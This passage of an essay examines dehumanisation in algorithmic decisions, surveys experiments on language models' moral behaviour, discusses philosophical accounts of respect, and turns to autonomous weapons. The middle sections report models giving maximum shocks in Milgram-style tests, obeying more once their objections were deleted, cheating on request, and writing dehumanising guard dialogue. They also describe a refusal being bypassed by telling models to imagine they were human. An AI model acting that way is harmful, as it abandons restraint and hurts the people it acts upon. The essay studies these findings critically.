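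*The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants’ Perceptions* reports three preregistered experiments, with 851 participants in total, that measured perceived dehumanisation directly. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened CVs using either software or its own staff, then rated how far they thought the company would treat them as objects or tools. On a seven-point scale, the ratings were about 0.6 to 0.8 points higher for software. Participants also found the company less attractive and were more inclined to speak badly of it when it used software.

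In the second and third experiments, some participants learned that they had advanced to the next stage and others that the company had rejected them. The software made both groups feel more like objects, so the reaction was not just resentment at losing. This fits Fritts and Cabrera's example of the dancer whose victory feels hollow.

However, the two job adverts also differed in how much effort they implied. One promised an "in-depth" screening by the human resources team, while the other said that software would select candidates automatically. Some participants may have been reacting to that difference in effort. They might have viewed a company whose staff glanced at each CV for ten seconds no more favourably than one that used software.

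All the participants were also imagining a job application. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* suggests that people who actually work under a machine may respond differently. In this 2025 experiment, 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers felt no less motivated or fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to its evaluations than to a human's.

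This may be because the work was routine, and Lee found that people mind algorithms less in routine matters. The outrage deficit may also extend to the victims themselves. A worker may take a low rating from a person as an insult, but see the same rating from a machine as a fact about her work. That spares her some distress, but it also makes her less likely to challenge a rating that is wrong. How people feel is therefore an unreliable guide to how well an organisation treats them, since applicants can feel like objects after a fair screening and workers can calmly accept poor treatment.

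Some people prefer a machine. Christian Pethig and Julia Kroenung reported in 2023 that unemployed women were more likely to choose an algorithm to assess their job prospects if the alternative was a man than if it was a woman. They expected the algorithm to be more objective than the man. In 2021, Bigman and colleagues found that after reading about racial and economic inequalities in medicine, people in the United States and Singapore became more willing to let algorithms decide which patients to treat first.

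People who expect prejudice from humans may also distrust machines. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti cite a 2018 survey in which 45% of Black Americans considered algorithms that assess people's finances unfair, compared with 25% of white Americans. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%. Someone who has often faced prejudice may hope that a machine will be free of it, or may suspect that the machine learned it from the same people. A woman who chooses the algorithm over a male assessor is relying on it to be unprejudiced, and whether she is right depends on the algorithm.

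## Whether machines show the same effects themselves

A woman who prefers an algorithm to a male assessor hopes to escape his prejudice. But even an unprejudiced machine might treat her badly if it shows some of the other effects that psychologists have found in people.

A scoring formula cannot morally disengage, because it has no moral restraints to switch off. It applies fixed weights to the values in a claimant's record, as it would to the measurements of a parcel. It has no dislike of the claimant and nothing to gain by refusing her.

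Most of the psychology of cruelty therefore doesn't apply to a formula. Its output doesn't get harsher after a long day or milder when the claimant is in the room. When the result is wrong, the fault usually lies in what the record leaves out, such as her stay in hospital, or in the outcome that the developers chose to predict. The remedies differ too. Learning the claimant's name and a few details might make an official less willing to treat her harshly, but adding her name to a formula's inputs would have no such effect and might provide a clue to her ethnicity.

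A formula can still reproduce the effects of other people's hostility. If officials disliked a group and refused its members more often, a formula trained to imitate their decisions will also refuse them more often.

Language models make the contrast with people less clear. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, registered a study that tests this contrast. In Hua's game, a player divides money and can first find out, for free, how each choice would affect someone else. A selfish player may prefer not to look, because ignorance lets him take the larger share and still think well of himself. A language model presumably has no self-image to protect, so if it also avoids the information, something else must explain its behaviour. The study is due to run until the end of 2026.

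### A face but no person

Image taggers are programs that label what a photograph shows. In 2015 the one in Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021) tested whether six image taggers would recognise people as people. They used 597 standardised portraits, in which everyone wore a grey T-shirt and a neutral expression.

Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers labelled every portrait as a person. Google's gave 492 of them no tag such as "person" or "human", although it tagged 482 of those with "face". Clarifai's labelled two portraits, both of Black people, "no person", though it also tagged both with "face".

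Barlas and colleagues report that the taggers failed more often on women and on Black people, and most often on Black women. Their counts clearly support the finding about women, since Google's tagger missed 94% of the women and 70% of the men. The finding about Black women is less certain. Imagga's tagger missed eight portraits, five of them of Black women, and the only portrait Watson's missed was of a Black woman. But Google's missed Black women less often than other women, at 88% compared with at least 96% of Asian, Latina and white women.

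A "no person" tag on a picture of someone looks like one of the most blatant forms of dehumanisation, an explicit denial that they are a person. The tagger has no attitudes, so on an attitude account the tag was dehumanising only if the developers were contemptuous or indifferent. On a treatment account, it depends on the tag's effects. A wrong tag may be only an insult in a photo library, but it could be dangerous in a system that has to detect people. A missing "person" tag is also weaker than a denial, because the tagger may simply have listed other things in the picture.

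### Five dollars for a hungry child

Language models learn from human writing, which includes both sympathetic stories about one child and contemptuous remarks about whole groups. The models could reproduce these patterns without having whatever causes sympathy and contempt in people.

Raiyan tested 16 models from nine companies for the identifiable victim effect, collecting 51,955 answers in ten experiments. In the basic version, a model read about a food crisis in Africa, either as the story of one named child or as statistics about millions of people. It then decided how many whole dollars out of five to donate. Raiyan reworded the scenarios and repeated each question several times.

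In the first experiment, which produced 3,726 of the answers, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The pooled Cohen's *d* was 0.22, about twice the average effect in humans for a single victim.

That average combines very different models. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the child and $3.18 to the statistical victims (*d* = 1.56), while GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, gave $3.27 to the child and $3.95 to the statistical victims (*d* = −0.85). Two models donated the full five dollars every time. Because *d* divides the gap by the spread of the answers, even a small gap can produce a noticeable *d* when a model's answers hardly vary. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a *d* of −0.30 on a gap of five cents.

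Raiyan suspects that instruction tuning strengthens the effect. This later stage of training teaches a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, and raters may like warmth. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B had a *d* of 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the version without this training. However, the two versions may differ in other ways, and a smaller instruction-tuned model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed no clear effect.

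In another experiment, Raiyan told the models to reason before answering. Calculation tends to reduce people's sympathy for an identified victim, so one might have expected reasoning to shrink the gap.

| What the model had to reason about | Given to one child | Given to statistical victims | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
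| The victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect, perhaps because each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another one more likely. Raiyan did not check this explanation against the models' written reasoning. Only the utilitarian instruction, about lives saved per dollar, removed the gap. It did so mainly by raising what the models gave to the statistical victims, rather than by lowering what they gave to the child.

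After learning about the effect, people gave less to Rokia, but the models gave her just as much as before and gave the statistical victims 18 cents less. Unlike Kogut and Ritov's participants, the models also gave as much to a fully described group of eight as to one fully described child. These differences suggest that the models reach a similar result through a different process.

Adding a child's age to a bare description increased the machines' donations, but then adding her sex, name and home city reduced them. A full story raised them again. Putting a name on a case file might therefore do little for the person it describes.

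No money changed hands in these experiments, so the models lost nothing by donating. The models also rated their own distress, and the ratings partly predicted how much they gave, but those ratings were only generated text too. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study and included an instruction to answer "as a person would", so the results may partly reflect the models' predictions of how people behave. Companies have since replaced many of these models.

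### Effects that appear on cue

Language models' training data probably includes the famous psychology experiments and their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate a real tendency from a performance of the known results by running each experiment in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either taken from the textbook version or newly invented with the same structure. The released data contain 41,904 answers.

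One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's test of conformity. People had to say which of three lines matched another line after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. About a third went along with the group. GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83% of the time, sometimes stating the correct length before choosing the wrong line. With invented symbols instead of lines, it conformed 39% of the time. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either version.

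Naming the experiment also produced a framing effect, in which people choose differently between a safe option and a gamble depending on whether the question describes gains or losses. The effect rose from 0.02 to 0.62, compared with about 0.50 in humans. It was even larger with invented material, so the model was not just repeating remembered numbers. It may have learned what such an experiment is supposed to show and answered accordingly.

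Other effects did not depend on the name. The model showed almost no tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, a common human mistake. Misleading numbers did not affect its answers to questions it could already answer correctly, but it copied them when asked about invented quantities. Copying them may have been sensible, since the prompt contained no other clue.

Bose ran four of the five main experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone, and none of them involved victims or dehumanisation. However, GPT-OSS-120B was among the models that most favoured the single child in Raiyan's experiment (*d* = 1.55). Raiyan's prompts usually did not name the effect, but they closely copied a well-known study, including the five dollars. A better test would use a new story and present the donation as ordinary office work. Until someone runs that test, the evidence on the identifiable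 victim effect supports at most "same outcome by another cause", and several models do not show the same outcome.

### Obedience

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early attempt to put language models through Milgram's experiment, had a model play 100 participants. Of these, 75 continued to the last shock, a somewhat larger share than in Milgram's study. This measures how well a model can write a plausible participant, not how it behaves when it has to act.

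*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested eleven models in the role of the teacher. A simple program played the experimenter and the learner. There were twelve shock buttons, and the model had to begin each reply with a word showing whether it had pressed the button or refused. If it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times in a session.

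The title makes the models sound more obedient than most of them were. In the version closest to Milgram's, eight of the eleven models gave the final shock in at most one of their 30 runs. The other three gave it in 15, 20 and 28 runs. Across all eleven models, about 20% of runs ended with the final shock, compared with the 65% of people who obeyed in Milgram's version without the victim's cries.

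Small changes to the record of the conversation made some models much more obedient. Developers often shorten this record to save money, so Pihlakas and Dagohoy deleted the models' comments and kept only whether they had pressed or refused. DeepSeek-V3 then gave the final shock in 18 of 30 runs, though it had never done so when its comments were kept. In another version, the program inserted button presses that the model had not chosen, and the number of runs in which GPT-OSS-120B gave the final shock rose from 1 to 9.

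Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that models tend to continue patterns in the text, so a long row of presses leads to another press. People in Milgram's experiment may also have found it hard to stop after many small steps, but the usual explanation is that they needed to justify what they had already done. A model could carry on without that need. The suggestion about models is still a hypothesis, though it fits the effect of deleting the comments.

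In the experiment, models that refused sometimes wrote an explanation without the required first word. The program treated the reply as invalid and asked again, and the second answer could be a press. An agency's software could lose a model's objection in the same way if, for example, it accepted only "eligible" or "ineligible" and the model replied that the file lacked a hospital letter.

In Calcalistech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes much higher obedience. His team ran a similar experiment 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a Kimi model, and 79% of the runs ended at 450 volts. Asked afterwards, the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones. But when a model refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine it was human.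 This instruction removes one reason for refusing and encourages the model to act out a famous story about human obedience. By contrast, Kimi K2.5 never gave the final shock in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's 240 runs with it.

A short description of the model's character can affect its behaviour as much as the orders do. In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), GPT-4o stopped at shock level 29 on average, but it stopped between levels 5 and 6 when the prompt gave it a highly agreeable personality. Agreeable versions often expressed concern for the learner and apologised to him.

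These results make the contrast between people and machines less clear. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, but the models don't always refuse. Bose asked GPT-OSS-120B to divide points between two arbitrary groups. It refused 24% of the time in one version of the task, but only about 2% once the prompt gave it a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable. Köbis and colleagues found that models readily cheated when asked. These two findings are the closest parallels in machines to moral disengagement. Restraint fails in both cases, but a person needs an excuse to avoid feeling guilty, and these experiments don't show that a model needs one.

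### Guards and prisoners

In 1971 Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and some of the guards became abusive. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) repeats the idea with pairs of language models. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the role of guard was enough to produce toxic and dehumanising language, without any instruction to do harm. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) likewise reports that antisocial behaviour emerged once the researchers assigned the roles.

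The resemblance to the students is mostly superficial. Fiction and history are full of brutal guards, so a model that has to write a guard's lines has plenty to imitate. One version of the prompt even included the researchers' aim of replicating the "infamous" Stanford experiment, the kind of cue that changed Bose's results.

A model that imitates contempt could hurt people even if it feels none. If a developer tells it to act as a tough fraud investigator, it may write letters that insult claimants. The prison simulation does not show whether playing this role would also change the model's decisions about claims.

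### Groups, distance and interchangeable people

People in a committee can share responsibility until nobody feels answerable. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six models judged moral dilemmas alone and in discussions between two or three copies of the same model. One dilemma was whether to push one person to his death to save five. After discussion, all six models rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. There was no clear change for dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as those that involved flicking a switch.

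Human groups shift in the same direction, which earlier research attributes to people paying more attention to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to them. This is the clearest example of the same outcome having different causes in people and models. The difference matters in practice because reminding a human committee of the consequences and reminding a group of models of the rules are different remedies. Neither result shows that responsibility became diffuse, because that would require someone to feel responsible first.

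Distance and anonymity don't affect a formula, which works the same way wherever the claimant lives and behaves no worse when it is anonymous. A language model never sees or hears the claimant unless someone supplies a picture or recording. It might respond to a sentence saying that she is in the next room, but it would be responding to the words.

Formulas treat people with the same features as interchangeable by design. It is harder to measure whether a language model does so. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) had groups of ten AI agents talk under growing social pressure, and counted how often they named one another or mentioned each other's circumstances. Of the four models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined this attention to individuals with careful and consistent moral reasoning. Fukui presents the measure as exploratory. Because it counts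 keywords, a refusal letter could score well on part of it just by repeating the claimant's name.

The remaining worry is that models might treat some groups of people with less care, as humans do. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests this with realistic decisions about treating pain, an area where doctors have a record of treating patients unequally. Four models assessed six medical cases while the researchers changed the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. Across 2,880 answers, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Changing the patient's identity altered the decision about opioid painkillers roughly as often as repeating the same question did.

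That is encouraging, though the models gave short answers to single questions, and the estimate for opioids was less precise than the others. The paper also cites a study of emergency triage by Jarrett and colleagues, in which race, language and insurance made no harmful difference but stigmatised characteristics did. Harris and Fiske's brain scans also found an effect for stigmatised people.

The pain study used the same kind of description for every patient, so it could not show whether a model treats a named person better than a numbered one. A direct test would give a model the same benefit claim many times, half the time with a name and half with a case number, and check whether decisions on the two versions differed by more than the model's usual inconsistency.

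## Whether a machine can respect a person

Suppose a language model passed that test and decided the named claim and the numbered one with equal care. The woman who made the claim could still complain that nobody had respected her. She might accept that the decision was correct, and even that an official would have reached the same one, but object to how it was made. Some philosophers think her complaint has merit, because a serious decision about a person calls for a kind of respect that a machine cannot give.

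### Two kinds of respect

Most people believe that everyone deserves respect, and also that some people deserve more of it than others. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall resolved this apparent conflict in a 1977 article, *Two Kinds of Respect*, by arguing that the word covers two different attitudes.

*Appraisal respect* is a high opinion of someone, usually of their character or of how well they do something. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it or lose it.

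*Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to some fact when deciding how to act. A hiker respects a mountain in this sense by packing for bad weather, and a lawyer respects a judge by standing when he comes in, even if she thinks poorly of him. Recognition respect for a person means giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person, and everyone has an equal claim to it. A judge who considers a defendant a thoroughly bad man can still respect him in this way by letting him speak, explaining the sentence to him and refusing to humiliate him.

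A credit score or a ranking of job applicants works like appraisal, since it measures people against a standard. A low score may be mistaken or unfair, but it does not in itself deny anyone recognition respect, any more than a bad exam mark does. People who complain that an agency treats them as a number rarely mean that their score was too low.

### Engaging with people and managing them

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described a related contrast in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If a stranger treads on a man's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if she did it out of contempt, but he will resent only the contempt. Strawson thought much of human life consists of such reactions to other people's good or ill will, including gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Someone who reacts in these ways treats the other person as a participant in a relationship who can answer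 for what she does.

The alternative is what Strawson called the objective attitude. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as seeing people as "needing to be treated or managed". An ordinary excuse does not lead to this attitude, because a woman who trod on the hand by accident is still someone who could have been to blame. According to the Open University, Strawson thought it appropriate to take the objective attitude towards people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. He added that anyone can take it towards anyone for a while, for example to plan a policy or to escape the strain of involvement.

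The objective attitude can be kind. A program that predicts which claimants will miss an appointment and sends them a reminder treats missed appointments as faults to prevent, and most claimants would be glad of the reminder. The attitude becomes a problem when an agency has no other way of dealing with people. A claimant who writes that she missed her appointment because she was in hospital has given a reason, and she deserves an answer to it. If the agency only uses her message to raise her predicted risk of missing the next appointment, it is managing her instead of answering her as it should.

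### The argument in four premises

Neither Darwall nor Strawson was writing about computers in these works, but their ideas support an argument against letting machines decide about people:

1. Grave decisions about people call for recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect for a person means giving weight to her standing as a person, because she is one.
3. No machine does this.
4. When a machine decides alone, nobody else does it for that case.

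If all four premises are true, then when a machine alone makes a grave decision about someone, that person does not get the respect she is owed. This holds however accurate the machine is, so better data and fairer error rates would not solve the problem. A single decision is enough for this failure of respect, whereas Killmister's corrosive dehumanisation wears away a group's standing over many cases.

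The conclusion does not count against a machine that advises an official, provided the official really makes the decision. It also leaves open whether machines should ever make grave decisions alone, because other considerations could outweigh the loss of respect.

### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), develops this argument for people who already have duties to each other, such as judges and defendants or doctors and patients. She argues that someone who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it will do to that particular life, and that this person should also communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It involves endorsing the judgement as one's own and facing its consequences, which in her view "ought not leave us cold". A judge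 who only reads out a program's sentence reports a result without bearing its moral weight.

Susienka's concern remains even when the decision is correct and everybody knows whose job it was to make it. The concern therefore differs from a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems fairly answerable for it.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. A judge who applies the law to the person in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is good. Susienka takes this point from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A court that automated its sentencing might lose the people who would notice that a punishment had become excessive. She supports this prediction with reasoning, not with evidence from courts.

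Susienka doubts that having a human check and sign the machine's decision would be enough. She quotes a 2019 Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung warned that supervisors may be reluctant to intervene and may become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. In Nevada, referees sign AI-drafted rulings on unemployment appeals, and the signature doesn't show what the referee reviewed. A referee who uses the extra ten to thirty minutes to read the claimant's letters and reconsider the result may well bear the weight of the ruling, but one who uses them to check the citations probably doesn't.

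Susienka overstates part of her case. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that she deserves a judgement about her own case instead of a report about people like her. But a surgeon who warns a patient that one in fifty people die during the operation has told him something important about his own situation. Human judges also rely on their experience of similar people. It would be more accurate to say that decision-makers should not settle for an estimate about a group when they could find out the facts about the individual.

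Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and she would not prevent people from having AI judges if they wanted them, for instance because courts in their country have a record of bias. She does not draw out the implication that if a defendant may choose an AI judge, he can waive recognition respect from a judge, as he can waive a lawyer. The harm to the judge's own capacities would remain, but it seems a weak reason to overrule a defendant who expects a prejudiced hearing.

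### What a parking fine shows

Small decisions are a problem for the first premise. A camera reads a number plate, a program finds no record of payment, and the driver gets a fine in the post. No human has thought about him, yet hardly anyone would say this wrongs him.

Defenders can reply that the premise covers only grave decisions, but they still have to explain why those decisions require someone to think about the individual. As a person, the driver has as much claim to recognition when he owes £60 as when he faces prison. If a program can fine him without disrespect, then respect does not always require someone to think about him individually.

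Perhaps a parking fine and a prison sentence call for the same respect, but giving it takes more work in sentencing. Whether a driver overstayed depends on when he arrived, when he left and what he paid. His hopes and history are irrelevant, so leaving them out doesn't slight him. The right length for a prison sentence may depend on what the offender understood, why he acted and how he has behaved since, and no form can list all of that in advance.

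On this explanation, the seriousness of a decision matters less than how much the right answer depends on the particular person. The two often go together, which may be why the premise sounds plausible, but the right answer to a minor decision can also depend on the person. If the driver overstayed because he had a heart attack at the wheel, even a £60 fine calls for someone who can listen to him.

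### Respect as a way of treating people

The second premise makes respect depend on the decision-maker's reasons. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes treating respect as something that people and devices do. Designers can then discuss whether a device behaves respectfully without first deciding whether it has moral capacities. This approach resembles the treatment account of dehumanisation.

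There are good reasons for this view. A nurse who secretly despises a patient but explains each procedure, asks permission and protects his privacy gives him most of what he could want from her. A benefits system that explained its decisions clearly and accepted corrections would likewise give claimants much of what they lack when an official ignores their letters.

The proposal still sets a standard that is hard for machines to meet. Seymour and colleagues draw on several traditions that disagree about what respectful treatment is. They imagine a smart thermostat that stops its owner from turning the heating down to a dangerous level, perhaps when he is trying to save money. A Kantian would object that the device overrides his choice. The philosopher Robin Dillon's idea of care respect supports the device more, because it includes responding to people's particular needs. Seymour and colleagues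 see Gmail's suggested replies as similarly mixed, because the feature saves the user time but frames answering another person as a chore.

Seymour and colleagues also think classifiers have a built-in limit, which they call the feature horizon. Facts that aren't among the recorded features, such as how a person came to have those features, cannot affect the outcome. So a scoring system can fail to respect a person on the treatment view as well, at least where the missing facts matter.

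Treating someone respectfully may not be enough to respect them. If a colleague leaves a man's diary unread only because she can't find it, she has not shown him respect. He wants to know that she would leave it unread even if it were lying open. This suggests that respect requires a reliable disposition as well as the right behaviour on one occasion. But a disposition need not be a feeling, and a machine could in principle have one.

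### Models that take account of persons

The third premise is clearly true of a scoring formula. Nothing in the formula represents the fact that a claimant is a person, so it cannot give that fact any weight.

Language models are harder to classify. Their training data includes much writing about what people owe each other, and some developers also train them on written statements of values. A model given a benefits file may produce an objection that the claimant has had no chance to reply, and a recommendation to wait until she has. The objection is a reason that concerns her standing as a person, and the recommendation fits it. If recognition respect only requires giving a fact proper weight in a decision, it is not obvious that a model cannot do this.

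Whether a machine can respect a person depends largely on whether respect has to be felt. Kriegel and Timmons, in *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons*, distinguish an emotion's role in someone's thought and action from what it is like to have it. They observe that moral philosophers have discussed respect almost entirely in terms of its role. Darwall's definition doesn't mention feeling either. A defender of the argument who insists that respect must be felt must therefore justify adding that requirement.

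Susienka holds that recognition requires self-consciousness, a body and a share in human vulnerability, and she cites others who think that machines lack what moral judgement requires. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, for example, argued in 2015 that moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities, including adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they fit together, seeing certain facts as moral considerations, and having moral experiences. They thought that robots could have none of these abilities. Current language models can at least competently imitate the first, so that part of their case is much less secure than it was. Whether a model has experiences of any kind is still an open question.

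If respect required feeling, many human decisions would also fail to be respectful. A tired magistrate at the end of a long list of cases may feel nothing about the last defendant and still give him a careful hearing. Susienka would say the magistrate is at fault for feeling nothing, but the defendant might reasonably prefer a careful hearing to a careless one from a magistrate who was moved.

If the role is what counts, researchers could test for it. They could give a model the same dispute about a withdrawn payment, once with a woman as the claimant and once with a large company, and compare what the model required before deciding. They could then vary the wording, the instructions and the pressure to finish quickly. A model that gave weight to people for the right reason should keep doing so despite these changes.

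The available evidence suggests that some models would do badly. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's version of the Milgram experiment, DeepSeek-V3 became far more obedient once the software deleted its earlier comments, which does not look like a stable disposition. But this is only one model, and the people in Milgram's own experiments also behaved differently when the set-up changed.

Susienka also replies that even if a machine could bear moral weight, it would lack the obligations that people have to one another. A stranger's apology, however sincere, is no substitute for one from the friend who caused the hurt. Similarly, a citizen facing prison may have a claim to hear from a fellow citizen who holds office under the same laws. This seems to be the most durable part of her argument, because progress in AI would not weaken it. However, it applies to fewer decisions. A credit card applicant, for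 example, has no such relationship with the bank's staff.

### The people who write the rule

The program that issues parking fines carries out a rule that people wrote. The councillors who adopted the rule may have argued about what drivers can afford, exempted disabled people and insisted on a right of appeal. If so, they gave weight to drivers as persons, although in advance and for everyone at once. This is an objection to the fourth premise, that nobody respects the person when a machine decides alone.

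Defenders will point to the words "for that case", since the councillors never considered this driver. But if they foresaw everything that matters about him, it is hard to see what he has lost. Their respect for him extends only to what they foresaw, so if something else about him matters, he needs somebody who can make an exception.

The objection works best for rules that people wrote down. When a program's weights were learned from old records, perhaps nobody decided that a change of address should count against a claimant. The developers chose the data and the outcome to predict, and a manager chose the threshold, but none of them considered whether it was fair to treat people who had moved with suspicion. With a language model, someone did write the instructions and may have thought hard about the people they would affect, but usually can't tell how much weight the model will give each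 sentence.

Human officials do not automatically respect people either. An official who rejects two hundred claims a day from a checklist gives the claimants no more consideration than a program would. If the argument is sound, he also fails to respect them, and its defenders should say so. It then becomes an argument for attentive decisions, which machines working alone fail to make and hurried officials often fail to make too. Seymour and colleagues similarly argue that human reviewers can ensure respect only if they have the time and care to look beyond the recorded features, but agencies usually buy such systems to spend less time on each case.

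### A fine, a lottery and a sentence

An automated parking fine easily passes the test of respect, provided that the driver can reach a person who can cancel it. Few facts matter to the decision, and the people who wrote the rule could foresee nearly all of them.

A transplant lottery is a tougher test because lives are at stake. Suppose two patients need the same liver, their chances of benefiting are equal, and a computer picks one at random. The other will probably die. The program doesn't understand what a patient is, yet the draw seems to respect both of them, arguably more than a committee that asked which of them had led the better life. A committee in Seattle did something close to that in the early 1960s, when it considered kidney patients' income, education and churchgoing before allocating scarce places on dialysis. In Darwall's terms, the committee used appraisal to choose between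 patients who had an equal claim to recognition.

The draw is respectful because whoever chose it refused to rank two patients with equal claims, and so had already given weight to each patient's standing. A grave decision therefore does not always require someone to deliberate over the individuals, and may even require that nobody does. Susienka's demand that someone communicate the decision still makes sense, since the patient who loses should not learn the result from an automatic message.

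Transplant services mostly allocate organs by medical criteria such as urgency, waiting time and how well the organ matches, often combined into points. This is a less comfortable case than a lottery because someone has decided how many months of waiting count as much as a better match, and a patient who loses by two points can fairly ask who decided that and why.

The argument is strongest for prison sentences. A sentence partly expresses blame, which makes sense only if the offender can answer for what he did. In terms of Strawson's contrast, a court that sets the length of a sentence from a prediction of reoffending treats the offender as a hazard to contain rather than as someone who can answer for his actions, even if the prediction is accurate. Susienka's example is COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its makers did not intend it to decide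 alone, but she reports that in practice it often has. She also reports that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, though the company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms.

Suppose two men receive the same five-year sentence for the same crime. A judge heard one of them, considered what he said about himself and told him why she thought five years was right. Software sentenced the other using the same information. The second man serves no extra time, but nobody with authority over him has judged that he deserves those years. He also had no chance to change anyone's mind, although he had a chance to change the information the software used.

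Mandatory sentences give some support to this view. When a legislature fixes the penalty, a judge may have to impose it on someone she thinks deserves less, and critics object that she cannot treat him as an individual. They made this objection long before courts used software. It may also apply to a machine that sentences alone, though it would apply less to a language model that read the defendant's whole file and heard his plea. Even then, no fellow citizen would take responsibility for the sentence.

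### Killing by machine

Once activated, an autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks its targets without further human intervention. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using such weapons. A person killed by one cannot appeal or receive an apology, so if recognition respect is ever necessary, it should be necessary here.

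Several writers have argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity even when they hit a lawful target. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is arbitrary unless a person has deliberated about whether it is justified. A machine can check a target against criteria, but it does not understand what it means to take a life. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator on unlawful killings, called in 2013 for a halt to developing these weapons. He later objected that the weapons reduce people to data points and leave them no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

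In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes. His 2016 article *Robots and Respect* considered what those who kill in war owe the enemy. Soldiers who try to kill each other can still recognise each other as human beings, and Sparrow thought the morality of war depends on keeping at least that minimal relationship. He suggested that sending a machine to choose whom to kill breaks this relationship and expresses disrespect for the enemy's humanity. He presented this as an attempt to explain a widespread intuition, and he thought the case for autonomous weapons was stronger than most critics admitted.

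The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued around 2010 that robots could one day behave more humanely in war than people do. A robot need not fear for its life, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge when soldiers on its side die. Arkin compared this with the record of human soldiers, citing a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He supported a moratorium on such robots until they could meet that standard.

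Arkin and the dignity writers are partly talking about different people. Arkin is thinking mainly of the civilians who would survive if robots made fewer mistakes, while Heyns and Sparrow are also thinking of the soldier whom the weapon correctly identifies and kills. If robots saved many civilians, it would be difficult to justify giving up the machines so that enemy soldiers could die by human decision. But robots might not save civilians overall, since an army might also use them to fight wars it would otherwise have avoided.

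Another reply to the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew fires at a set of coordinates and kills people it has never seen. A landmine may lie in the ground for years and then explode under whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, most killing in modern war fails the test, and autonomous weapons are not unusual in failing it.

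The comparison with shells is weaker than it looks, because a person decides to fire a shell at a particular place and moment and can weigh who is likely to be there. With an autonomous weapon, the person may decide only to send it into an area, and the software then selects targets from the people it finds. In that respect it is closer to a mine. Mines are an awkward precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they go on maiming civilians after a war ends.

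A well-designed autonomous weapon could spare a soldier who is surrendering, which a mine cannot do. If respect depends on how a person is treated, that weapon would be more respectful than a mine or a shell. If respect requires someone to give weight to the victim's standing, all three may fail, though the gunner who fired the shell could have given it weight.

The reply therefore seriously weakens any claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful. It does not refute the more modest claim that someone should decide on each attack with a reasonable idea of whom it will kill. An autonomous weapon that operates for hours over a town would routinely fail to meet this standard, which artillery crews also sometimes fail to meet. Susienka's version of the argument adds little in this case. She distinguishes weapons from her own examples because decisions in war are often rushed and a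 soldier does not owe the enemy the kind of duty of care that a doctor owes a patient.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

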